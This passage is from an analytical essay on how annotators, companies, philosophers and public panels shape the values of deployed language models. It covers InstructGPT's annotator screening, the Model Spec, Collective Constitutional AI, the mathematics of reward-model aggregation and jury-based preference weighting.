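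| VAL-Bench (Gupta and colleagues) | 2025 | 114,745 pairs | A model, from Wikipedia | A model; people judged 200 samples | Model's scores compared with people's | No correct side |
| Reddit value labels (Nie and colleagues) | 2025 | About 2,900 | Reddit users | GPT-4o; two people checked 290 | Weighted kappa about 0.7 | Kept, as approximate labels |
| Reasons study (Machidon and colleagues) | 2026 | 500 | Taken from ETHICS | Three of five annotators | Kappa 0.755 | Majority vote; range of reasons kept |
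| Interface study (Ye and colleagues) | 2026 | One request for each student, from a pool of 15 | Taken from OpenAI's dataset | Five computer science students | Not applicable | Each student worked alone |

Only GenEth and MoReBench clearly relied on philosophers' judgements, and only GenEth used their verdicts as training labels. Peterson's survey and the annotations by Lazar's lab are further examples, but they are small. ETHICS alone has about 130 times as many examples as MoReBench, although each MoReBench case involved far more expert work. These projects aren't a random sample, so they can't show precisely how often alignment researchers recruit philosophers as labellers, but together with the reviews they make it unlikely that this happens often.

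Like philosophers, engineers rarely labelled the large public datasets. They chose the theories, wrote the instructions, set the agreement threshold and, more recently, selected the model that would do the labelling. Engineers would still make all of those decisions if philosophers replaced the crowd workers. Involving philosophers in choosing the cases and deciding what to do with the disputed ones might give them more influence than having them label the data.

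## Who sets the values of deployed chat models

Research datasets usually come with a description of who labelled them. But most people encounter a model's values through a commercial chatbot, and companies choose how much to publish about their labelling. OpenAI gave an unusually full account in 2022 when it explained how it had trained InstructGPT. Since then, developers have published less about their annotators, but the written principles that now replace part of the annotators' work have become public.

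### How InstructGPT's researchers chose their annotators

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe hiring about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data company. Most lived in the United States or Southeast Asia, and three-quarters were under 35. The researchers used a screening test to look for people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful responses.

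In part of the test, the researchers labelled examples for sensitivity themselves and measured how often candidates agreed with them, according to their explanation quoted in *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022). *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) presents this procedure as a way to get high-quality feedback. In the diagnosis case, however, a candidate who agreed with the researchers would get the same score whether she had read the request carefully or simply shared their view of privacy.

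Suppose the researchers tend to put privacy before honesty, and 100 people apply, half of whom also put privacy first and half of whom put honesty first. The test has 20 cases, and the researchers hire anyone who matches at least 15 of their answers. Twelve cases are easy, and every candidate has a 95% chance of matching the researchers on each. The other eight are conflicts between privacy and honesty. On each of these, a privacy-first candidate has an 80% chance of matching the researchers, and an honesty-first candidate has a 20% chance. About 99% of the privacy-first candidates will pass, but only about 13% of the honesty-first candidates.

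About 88% of the people hired will then put privacy first. When they judge thousands of new conflicts between privacy and honesty, they will give the researchers' preferred answer about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if all 100 applicants had judged them. The researchers' view therefore shapes the data even though they labelled none of the new cases. This can happen without anyone intending it, and someone who checked only the easy cases would find nothing unusual.

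These numbers are invented, and the real effect on InstructGPT may have been small. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening them. The screened annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the unscreened group. If screening had made the annotators much more alike, the screened group should have had the higher rate. Both groups preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of GPT-3, the model it was built on, at about the same rate.

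However, most of the requests had little to do with moral conflict. Nearly half asked the model to generate text, and many others asked it to answer questions or brainstorm. A small group of moral cases could have gone very differently without changing these averages much. The researchers also trained reward models on data from four-fifths of their annotators and tested them on the remaining fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the annotators they had been trained on and 69.6% of those made by the others. This suggests that no single annotator had much effect overall, but all of these annotators came from the screened group that produced the training data.

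Ouyang and colleagues call the agreement among annotators "quite high", and point out that researchers on an earlier summarisation project agreed with each other only 73% of the time. If two people choosing at random would agree half the time, the annotators' 72.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. That leaves a lot of disagreement, most of which the training data didn't record because, for reasons of cost, only one annotator judged most of the comparisons. Each annotator ranked between four and nine responses to a request, and ranking nine responses produces 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 comparisons. One annotator could therefore have supplied 36 comparisons for the diagnosis case, with nobody else's judgements to check them against.

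### Instructions that change the answer

The researchers also wrote the instructions and answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because the researchers said these were what they really cared about. They did not prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness during training because that would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later work.

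In the diagnosis case, an annotator following the training instructions would probably choose response A because it supplies the cover story the user asked for. Under the evaluation instructions, the same annotator, with the same values, might choose B because the cover story could harm the mother.

For borderline cases, the evaluation instructions also suggested that annotators consider which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant helping them with the task. This test is reasonable for a request to write an email. In the diagnosis case, it puts annotators in the patient's position, and no instruction tells them to imagine themselves in the mother's. An annotator who privately sided with her could still choose A in good faith, because the test favors A.

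Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned the model to the preferences of their annotators, the customers whose requests they used, and themselves, and so indirectly to those of OpenAI. Most of the customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees. The researchers don't claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences, and they think it is impossible to align a system with everyone's preferences at once. They cite Gabriel's call for fair principles, but explain that for simplicity they aligned the model to what they inferred the user intended.

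### Objectives at five companies

Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, searched the published documentation of six model families for answers to the same ten questions. The families were OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. All six aim at some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. These criteria come from a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, who chose them partly because they are simple and memorable. Chalkidis suggests that we can regard Askell and her colleagues as an "undeclared authority" for the other companies, which adopted the framework without much discussion.

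Chalkidis found no statement about who had chosen the objectives for Llama, Gemma or Qwen, and concluded that development teams most likely chose them on their companies' behalf. This is plausible because no other decision-maker appears in the documentation, but there is no direct evidence for it. Google describes an internal council that reviews its Gemini models, but it is unclear whether the council helps set their objectives. In 2022 Anthropic's researchers wrote that such questions should not be left to researchers alone, and raised the possibility of an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise. Chalkidis found no sign that any of the companies had given such an organisation this role.

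The companies have also handled conflicts between objectives differently. Meta asked people writing example responses for Llama 2 to put harmlessness before helpfulness when a request could lead to a problematic answer. OpenAI gave the opposite instruction for InstructGPT's training data. Anthropic's researchers collected judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then adjusted how much each set counted.

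Annotators judge which of two responses is more helpful and which is more harmful, but researchers decide how much each judgement counts, and their weighting can change which response the model favours. Suppose the helpfulness data favour response A by 2 points and the harmlessness data favour B by 3. If the two sets count equally, the model will lean towards B. If the researchers give helpfulness 70% of the weight, A gains 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 and B gains 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, so the model will lean towards A.

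Chalkidis nevertheless finds that annotators keep substantial discretion, because instructions rarely explain how to resolve such conflicts, but argues that guidelines and training heavily bias how they use it. These findings are compatible, since an annotator may be free to decide whatever the instructions leave open, but a company that screens annotators for agreement with its own team has tended to hire people who will decide as that team would. Anthropic's crowd workers in 2022, whom the researchers had not screened in this way, probably had more freedom in practice.

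Most of this evidence comes from documents published in 2022 and 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described their early projects in some detail, but later reports focus on test results and new abilities. Chalkidis thinks commercial secrecy may be part of the reason, but also notes that companies increasingly train on data produced by models. Meta reported that models had produced most of its training data by the time of Llama 3.

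### A model that applies the rules

A behaviour document can replace many human labels when a model applies the document's principles, as in Constitutional AI. It also lets a developer change a rule without collecting new judgements. InstructGPT's reward-model data covered 33,000 requests. If OpenAI had later decided that the assistant should not help anyone deceive a family member, it would have had to find the relevant requests and pay people to rank the responses again. With a behaviour document, one employee could add a sentence and have a model apply it to all 33,000 requests.

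OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the "Model Spec Ranker", a model that judges responses by applying the company's Model Spec. OpenAI built it to compare the Model Spec with public opinion, not to train a chatbot. Researchers told the ranker simply to apply the text, but they acknowledge that it had already learned from data related to human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. They also expect that a different underlying model would rank some responses differently.

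Earlier annotators can therefore still influence a system that no longer collects labels from them. If they usually preferred responses that protected users' privacy, a model trained on their choices may interpret a vague rule about respecting users as favouring privacy. OpenAI's staff can explain what a passage was meant to say, but the company notes that they can't do so for the hundreds of thousands of rankings its method needs. So most rankings depend on how the model interprets the rule.

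### Who writes the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) says that the first draft drew on the company's existing documentation, its research and its experience of designing model behaviour. By March 2026, according to OpenAI, people from research, engineering, product, safety, policy, legal, communications and global affairs were commenting on drafts. A broad group from several functions approves the final changes. OpenAI doesn't name the group's members or explain what happens if they can't agree, though it reports that real consensus is often possible once people write down the trade-offs precisely.

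Philosophy isn't among the functions that OpenAI lists, though the company may well employ philosophers in research or policy. Engineers don't have sole control, since lawyers, policy staff and communications staff also take part. These people might notice different problems with the diagnosis case. A lawyer might worry about medical privacy, while someone in communications might worry about press coverage if a chatbot helped a teenager hide an illness.

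OpenAI is wary of training models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society. It argues that it would then be deciding moral questions very broadly. It therefore has models follow a chain of command, in which some rules are fixed and others are defaults that users or developers can change. In one Model Spec example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and stressing the need to justify the business ethically counts as a violation.

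Having the model help without comment is still a moral decision. It rests on a view about how much an assistant should respect a user's choices, and someone who believes that selling tobacco is seriously wrong could reject it. In the diagnosis case, the same approach would count against a version of response B that began with a lecture on honesty. The writers also decide which rules users can override. The patient could ask the model to set aside a default rule against deceiving third parties, but a fixed rule would protect the mother whatever the patient wanted.

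### Philosophers on the staff

Philosophers have had a more visible part in writing Anthropic's constitution. The January 2026 version credits Amanda Askell as its main author and says Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts. Both are philosophers at the company. Askell was also one of InstructGPT's authors and led the 2021 paper that all six model families in Chalkidis's survey followed. She has probably had more influence on how chatbots behave than almost any crowd worker, however many cases they labelled.

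Philosophers have therefore probably affected deployed models far more by writing objectives and principles than by labelling cases. Whoever writes a constitution also has to decide how much one value matters compared with another. Philosophers disagree on many such questions, so which philosopher a company chooses could matter as much as whether it chooses a philosopher or an engineer. A company can also hire philosophers whose views it already likes. This is much like screening annotators by agreement, except that each philosopher hired has far more influence.

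Anthropic trains its models on the constitution and publishes it as a company document, so the company decides which passages to adopt, whoever drafts them. Earlier versions drew on outside sources, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Chalkidis thinks a principle on disability rights, added for Claude 3, most likely came from *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), a project that drafted a constitution from public input.

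Ouyang and colleagues cite an argument for fair principles by Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind. A philosopher employed by an AI company can raise an objection before engineers have built a system, while the design is still easy to change. But philosophers who depend on the company for their salary may find it harder to object to a profitable product, as engineers do. A university philosopher would be freer to criticise the product but might not learn about it until its release.

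There is less evidence that companies pay philosophers as annotators. Scale AI supplied some of InstructGPT's contractors and later worked with researchers who recruited philosophers for MoReBench, but those philosophers wrote criteria for testing models. The screening Chalkidis describes covered reading and writing skills, sensitivity to harmful content and agreement with the development team. None of the companies reported looking for annotators with training in ethics.

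### What happened when OpenAI asked the public

OpenAI has also asked the public for its views on model behaviour. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. In August 2025 the company reported on a larger effort to turn such views into changes to the Model Spec. It recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their answers in their native language.

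The participants didn't read the Model Spec. Each reviewed 5 to 20 requests for which the ideal response might be a matter of opinion. For each request, they ranked four responses, explained their ranking, scored a set of ready-made criteria and wrote criteria of their own. OpenAI then compared their rankings with the Model Spec Ranker's and looked for changes to the Model Spec that would bring the two closer. It later released the data for other researchers.

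| Step | Who carried it out |
|---|---|
| Choosing the requests | OpenAI's researchers |
| Writing the four responses | Language models |
| Ranking the responses and giving reasons | About 1,000 members of the public |
| Working out which response the Model Spec favours | A language model |
| Turning disagreements into proposed changes | A researcher in one version, a language model in another |
| Accepting or declining the changes | OpenAI's internal reviewers |

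On average, participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Agreement on these subjects could be much lower than the average. For example, if they made up a tenth of the cases and people agreed with the ranker on only 35% of them, 85% agreement on everything else would still produce an average of 80%.

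It is also hard to know how much of the agreement was due to the Model Spec. The ranker had already learned from human preferences, so it might have matched the public fairly well even with a poorly written document. OpenAI could have tested this by giving the ranker no document, or a deliberately different one, and measuring how far agreement fell.

OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes, postponed others and set some aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the results, reports that one adopted change concerned political content, while OpenAI declined proposals on tailored political content and on erotica. OpenAI explains that its reviewers considered dangers that participants could not see in a single conversation. For example, a permissive rule might allow political manipulation on a huge scale even if each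 message seemed harmless.

That is a good reason not to adopt a ranking automatically, but a weaker reason for OpenAI to decide alone, because it could have explained the danger to the participants and asked them again. It also didn't show them the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their own views in the new wording. OpenAI accepts that people need more context and time to deliberate, and two of the five students in the interface study by Ye and colleagues changed their ideal answers after exploring alternatives.

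The company was also less likely to accept changes to high-authority rules in the Model Spec. The public therefore had the best chance of changing the defaults, many of which users can already override. A participant who thought chatbots should never help patients deceive their families would have found it harder to get that view adopted as a fixed rule than as a default, though only a fixed rule would reliably protect the mother.

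### What outsiders can't see

A chatbot might refuse to write the cover story because of a sentence in a behaviour document, because the model classified the user as probably under 18, because it learned from annotators who disliked lying, or because a separate safety filter intervened. The user sees the same refusal in each case. OpenAI says that the Model Spec doesn't describe all of its training or every distinction in its internal policies, and that a product contains other layers besides the model. Outsiders also can't assume that a mismatch between the Model Spec and the model's behaviour is a mistake, because OpenAI usually writes the document to describe the behaviour it wants up to three months in the future.

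A list of authors doesn't show who had power over a decision. A philosopher may have drafted a sentence because a lawyer insisted on it, or may have drafted a compromise after losing an argument with a product manager. Successive versions of the Model Spec are public, so anyone can see what changed between them, but often not who asked for the change or what the alternatives were. In 2025 OpenAI explained why it had declined some of the public's proposals, but its account of how staff revise the Model Spec has no comparable list of rejected proposals from engineers, lawyers or others at the company.

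## What changes in a model when its annotators change

Researchers can train copies of the same model, each on different people's judgements, to find out whether other annotators would have produced a different chatbot. The mathematics of reward models also gives some idea of what to expect.

### How two groups' choices become one reward

Developers most often train reward models with the Bradley-Terry formula, where a response's reward is its score:

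P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

When the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A difference of 1 makes it 73%, and a difference of 2 makes it 88%. Training applies the formula in reverse, searching for the rewards that make the annotators' choices most likely. If many people have judged the same pair, the best-fitting difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the share who chose A to the share who chose B.

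Suppose a user asks for a job reference that hides a friend's dismissal for theft. Response A declines to hide the dismissal, and response B writes the reference as requested. Imagine that 80% of philosophers and 30% of engineers prefer A. The reward difference then depends on who supplies the comparisons:

| Comparisons from philosophers | Overall share preferring A | Reward of A minus reward of B |
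|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.20 |
| 40% | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 45% | −0.20 |
| 0% | 30% | −0.85 |

Training pushes the chatbot towards A if philosophers supply more than 40% of the comparisons, and towards B if they supply less. A group's share of the comparisons may differ a lot from its share of the annotators. If 20 philosophers judge 100 pairs each and 80 engineers judge 10 pairs each, the philosophers are a fifth of the annotators but supply 71% of the comparisons.

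With an even mix, the reward model predicts that any annotator has a 55% chance of preferring A, which is wrong for both groups. It can't do better, because its input contains the request and the responses but not the annotator's profession. It also can't distinguish this divided pool from one in which every annotator was nearly indifferent. The reward difference of 0.20 is small enough that something unrelated to the moral question, such as a clearer style, could outweigh it.

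### How a majority's favourite can lose

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything, such as an annotator's profession, that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. The paper proves that a reward model trained on data with hidden context ranks responses by their Borda count, the average share of annotators who prefer a response to each of the alternatives. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared.

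In a hypothetical extension of the diagnosis case, annotators also see a response C, which refuses to help and says nothing more. Engineers make up 60% of the annotators, and they all rank the cover story (A) first, the offer to plan a conversation (B) second and C last. The other 40% are philosophers, who rank B first, C second and A last.

| Response | Share preferring it to A | To B | To C | Average |
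|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (cover story) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (plan a conversation) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C (bare refusal) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward because every annotator prefers it to C, even though most prefer A to both B and C. Without C, A would have beaten B by 60% to 40%, so whoever supplies the candidate responses can change the outcome by adding one that nobody ranks first.

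The engineers could also make A win by lying. If they all claimed to prefer C to B, the averages would become 60% for A, 40% for B and 50% for C. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators who want to influence a model therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences. Crowd workers paid by the task may not care enough to do so, but a panel of experts with strong moral views might.

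Comparisons also don't record how much a response matters to anyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students, so training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention it less. If 80% of users each lose 1 point of benefit from seeing the information and the other 20% each gain 10, the average user gains 1.2 points, but four in five comparisons go against showing it.

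Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, however many are collected, so a developer would have to ask people how strongly they feel. They also warn that giving more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous. In the diagnosis case, a few annotators who were furious about any deception could outweigh many who mildly preferred to help the patient.

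Ordinary carelessness does less harm than a difference between professions. If hidden context adds the same kind of random error to every response, the reward model generally still ranks the responses by their average benefit, so replacing a tired annotator with an alert one may leave the ranking unchanged. A difference between professions raises the scores of some responses and lowers those of others, so replacing an engineer with a philosopher may change the ranking.

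### Replacing a company's principles with the public's

*Collective Constitutional AI*, by researchers at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, tested what happens when the public supplies the principles in a model's constitution. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and geography, leaving out people who weren't familiar with generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The researchers kept 275 proposals after removing duplicates and unusable ones.

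To choose among these, the researchers used software that sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. For each statement, they multiplied the two groups' rates of agreement, and they kept statements that scored above about 0.72. A statement with 98% support in one group and 60% in the other would score 0.59 and fail, even if the first group were so large that nearly all participants supported it.

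*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, since principles that most participants chose would govern. Multiplying the two groups' agreement rates partly addresses this, because either group can block a principle. But it doesn't protect a minority spread across both groups. If 5% of each group strongly opposed a statement and everyone else agreed with it, the statement would score 0.90. A minority also can't get its own principle adopted this way.

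The researchers then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. They kept everything else the same, including the human feedback on helpfulness. The two constitutions shared roughly half their ideas, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity, access for people with disabilities, and what the model should do rather than what it should avoid.

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
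|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Reliance on social stereotypes | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |
| Similarity to Americans' political opinions | 2 to 3 points lower for every political group | 2 to 3 points higher for every political group |

Human raters found no significant difference between the models in helpfulness and a barely significant one in harmlessness. The models differed more on questions the researchers wrote to bring out differences. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why the evidence shows it was real, while the other model declined to answer. These examples show that the constitutions can lead to different behaviour, but not how often they do in ordinary use.

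Surprisingly, the model trained on the public's principles scored lower on how closely its political opinions matched the public's. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give political opinions, which fits the public's request for impartiality. People may want a chatbot to behave differently from how they would themselves. Philosophers, for example, might choose B in the diagnosis case and still write a principle that the model should leave family decisions to the user. Asking a group for labels could therefore produce a different model from asking it for principles.

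Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing developers with the public, because a small group at an AI company had chosen the standard principles. But the researchers made many decisions on the public's behalf. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, reworded others, and removed some that training on a constitution couldn't achieve, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". They also didn't specify how the model should resolve conflicts between principles. In the diagnosis case, a constitution that supports both privacy and honesty would not settle whether to write the cover story. The tests also didn't directly measure how well either model followed its constitution.

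### Training the same models on different groups' ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues changed the raters instead of the principles. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The researchers then trained copies of seven language models on different groups' ratings, using the same number of ratings from each group they compared.

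| Ratings used in training | Difference between the resulting models |
|---|---|
| Liberals or conservatives | Emotional awareness 4.9 points higher with liberals' ratings |
| White or Black raters | Emotional awareness 4.6 points higher with White raters' ratings |
| Women or men | Toxicity 3.5 points lower with women's ratings |

These effects were fairly small but statistically significant, and they were consistent across the seven models. They were also limited to the quality that people had rated. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings instead of men's made no significant difference to emotional awareness.

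Conservative and Black participants rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did, and men found them less toxic than women did. In each comparison, the model trained on the stricter group's ratings scored better. These scores don't establish that White or liberal raters produce better models. One plausible explanation for the difference is that lenient ratings give training less to correct. GPT-4o-mini also scored all the finished models, and although it agreed with human experts 85% of the time, a single judge can't show which model each group would prefer. If Black raters meant something different by emotional awareness, a model trained on their ratings could suit them better and still get a lower score.

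Training a model on a group's views doesn't always bring it closer to that group. *Population Fidelity* (2026) tested models after training them towards German or Mexican views, using a score for how faithfully a model represents a population. Training towards German views improved the score in 42.5% of comparisons with demographic subgroups and lowered it in 49.7%. The figures for Mexican views were 40.8% and 48.5%. Even for subgroups within Germany, training towards German views improved the score in only 18 of 48 comparisons. A developer who trained a model on philosophers' judgements would therefore need to check whether its verdicts had become more like philosophers', especially on cases outside the training data.

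None of these experiments grouped annotators by profession, and no published study appears to have trained the same model once on engineers' judgements and once on philosophers'. Researchers could do so with existing methods. They could give both groups the same moral cases and instructions, train copies of one model on equal numbers of judgements from each, and ask new engineers and philosophers to rate the results without knowing which model produced them. They would also need to train two models on separate samples of engineers. If those two differed as much as the engineers' and philosophers' models did, the researchers couldn't attribute the difference to profession.

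### Differences between groups and within them

DICES, a dataset of safety ratings, shows why the comparison needs many annotators. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had people rate conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Annotation projects typically collect three to five ratings per item. In the smaller part of DICES, 104 Americans each rated all 350 conversations, not counting 19 people the researchers removed for poor work. With so many ratings of each conversation, researchers can compare groups on the same material.

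A trust and safety expert also labelled each of the 350 conversations, so researchers can use DICES to compare an expert's judgements with those of a varied group of laypeople. But such an expert may not have studied moral philosophy, and one expert label per conversation doesn't show how much experts disagree.

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, offer a way to separate group differences from general disagreement. They measure how far members of a group agree with one another, then divide this by how far they agree with outsiders:

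group association = agreement within the group / agreement with outsiders

Suppose philosophers' agreement, measured on a scale like kappa, is 0.5 among themselves and 0.4 with engineers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 1.25, which suggests that being a philosopher is related to how they judge. If both figures were 0.3, the ratio would be 1, and philosophers would disagree with each other a great deal, but just as much with engineers. To test whether chance could explain a ratio above 1, researchers can shuffle the labels "philosopher" and "engineer" among the annotators many times and count how often the random groups produce a ratio at least as large.

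The choice of groups also matters. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite earlier research in which safety ratings differed little by race or gender alone but did differ between groups defined by both. A study that recorded only profession could miss a disagreement between, say, women in philosophy and men in engineering, or mistake a difference between men and women for one between professions. The choice of measure can also matter. In DICES, Latino raters had the highest agreement with one another by a measure that corrects for chance, while white raters had the highest by two others, including the share who gave the most popular answer.

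Disagreement within groups is usually large. In Ali and colleagues' study, people gave different ratings to the same response in about 85% of cases. Within each demographic group, agreement on toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44 on a measure similar to kappa. It was 0.38 both among women and among men, yet the two groups' average ratings differed enough to produce measurably different models. A systematic difference in average ratings can therefore affect a model even when it does little to predict any one person's ratings. This is relevant to engineers and philosophers because Jakesch and colleagues found that AI practitioners also varied much more among themselves than they differed as a group from the public.

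*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers a much wider range of people. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses. They chose their own topics, but the researchers encouraged them to raise values and controversies. The ranking of the models depended on who was rating. Compared with its overall rank, one model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven places among those in Africa. The ranking also depended on the topic, since some models did well on controversial subjects and badly on everyday requests. If engineers and philosophers chose their own prompts, they might seem to prefer different models only because they had asked about different things.

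Kirk and colleagues also simulated giving small groups the power to choose a model for everyone. Larger representative panels were less likely to choose a model that people rated poorly. When only men chose, the result was generally worse for the US population. Panels of 100 white people seemed to do slightly better for the population on average than representative panels of the same size, but they did worse for people who weren't white, which average satisfaction alone would not show.

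No choice satisfied most people. Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite when shown with three others. The simulation used existing models, so it doesn't show what would happen if each panel trained its own.

A later project collected more data, though not about professions. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), 23,404 people in Britain and the United States compared 28 models, with quotas for location, age, ethnicity and politics. If such projects also asked people about their work and training, researchers could look for differences between engineers and philosophers without a separate study. They would probably have to recruit extra philosophers, however, because there are so few.

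### Asking annotators what shaped their judgement

Demographic labels describe annotators but don't show whether those characteristics affected a particular judgement. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowd workers to reflect on their identities and backgrounds. The workers then rated the fairness of short texts, marked the words that had influenced them, and said which parts of their background seemed relevant. The researchers later interviewed five of the workers.

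The workers often cited several parts of their identity in their explanations, and the relevant parts changed from task to task. Some workers recognised the limits of their own experience or changed their view, while others found the exercise emotionally demanding. In the diagnosis case, a philosopher might report that their judgement came from having once hidden an illness, not from studying ethics. Anyone using a dataset that recorded only "philosopher" would attribute the judgement to the wrong cause.

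The study was small and qualitative, so it doesn't show how often reflection changes a label. People may also be mistaken about what influenced them, as philosophers presumably were when the order of cases affected their verdicts. Workers spent an average of 32 minutes on a task with two rounds of labelling, which would be too slow for the tens of thousands of requests in a typical preference dataset. A developer could reserve the method for contested cases, where knowing why people disagree would help most.

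### Four ways to handle a minority view

Suppose that 30 philosophers and 70 engineers judge the job reference. With the same preferences as before, 24 of the philosophers and 21 of the engineers choose A, making 45 people in all. The other 55 choose B. The developer could handle this disagreement in several ways:

| Method | What happens to the view that A is better | What the engineer still has to choose |
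|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | It disappears from the label | Who votes, and how to break ties |
| Modelling each annotator | The system can predict who would hold it, if the models are accurate | How to combine the predictions |
| Choosing a jury | Its influence depends on who is on the jury | Which groups to include, and in what proportions |
| Keeping the full distribution | It remains on record as 45% | What the chatbot should do when people are divided |

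Majority vote, the simplest way to combine ratings, did fairly badly in an experiment by Ali and colleagues. They trained models on the same toxicity ratings combined in different ways, then measured how far toxicity fell compared with the untrained models. It fell by 24.2 points when they kept every rating, 22.9 when they averaged the ratings, 15.8 when they used majority vote, and 3.9 when they used only responses on which all raters agreed.

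Keeping every rating and taking a majority vote gave results 8.4 points apart, more than twice the 3.5-point difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's. At least in this experiment, the engineer's choice between those methods mattered more than whether women or men supplied the ratings.

Part of this may be due to the amount of data, since the unanimous set included only the roughly 15% of responses on which raters fully agreed. The amount of data can't easily explain why averaging did better than majority vote, since both reduce several ratings to one. Averaging keeps some of the dissent, because a single severe rating can move the average without changing the majority. Keeping dissent helped to reduce toxicity, but it wouldn't necessarily improve moral judgements about the job reference, where it is less clear which direction counts as an improvement.

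Modelling each annotator preserves more information in principle. A system could learn how each of the 100 people tends to judge, then predict their vote on a new case. The engineer could count the predictions equally, give philosophers more weight on some subjects, or change the weights later without collecting new labels. But the predictions may be poor. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (*Will Annotators Disagree?*, 2025) tested three ways to model individual annotators who had identified the values behind political and religious arguments. They used the predictions to work out where the annotators would disagree.

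The best of the three scored 0.36 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, while random guessing scored 0.51. Models trained directly to flag disagreement did much better, with the best scoring 0.80. The comparison wasn't entirely even, because the researchers could balance the training data only for the direct method. It also concerned the values behind arguments and used only four annotators. Still, the results suggest that it is easier to predict whether people will disagree than who will take which side. If a model flagged the job reference, a developer could send it to more annotators, but the flag wouldn't show that philosophers and engineers were the ones who disagreed.

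A jury gives the engineer more direct control. With equal numbers of philosophers and engineers, expected support for A rises from 45% to 55%, which changes the result even though no one has changed their mind. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) drew a jury of 145 people from 1,394 PRISM participants by sortition, the kind of lottery used to select citizens' assemblies, so that the jury would roughly match the US population on seven characteristics, including age, religion and education. They then trained Llama models on the jury's preferences alone, everyone's preferences, or everyone's preferences weighted by each person's chance of selection.

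GPT-5.2 judged which model's answers best followed the public's principles from *Collective Constitutional AI*. Among the largest models, the jury's version beat the version trained on everyone in 61.8% of comparisons, and the weighted version beat it in 52.0%. The advantages grew with model size, though none of the models was large by current standards.

It isn't clear how much of the jury's success came from being representative. In theory, the weighted method has the same training objective as averaging over all the juries the lottery could have drawn, so the two versions should perform similarly. Sana and colleagues drew only one jury, so some of its larger gain may be specific to that jury. Training also repeated the jury's comparisons about 20 times, compared with twice for the full dataset. Sana and colleagues found the same ranking when they trained the jury's model for fewer steps,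 though its lead over another demographically matched group shrank slightly. The quotas followed the US population, but only 56 of the 145 jurors were in the United States.

The engineer still has to decide what a jury should represent. A jury that matched the public would contain hardly any philosophers, which makes sense if the aim is to give everyone a fair say. To use philosophers' skill in finding objections, the engineer would have to reserve places for them and justify the number. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that demographic quotas are an imperfect substitute for values. A jury could match the population on all seven characteristics and include nobody who thinks lying to an employer is always wrong.

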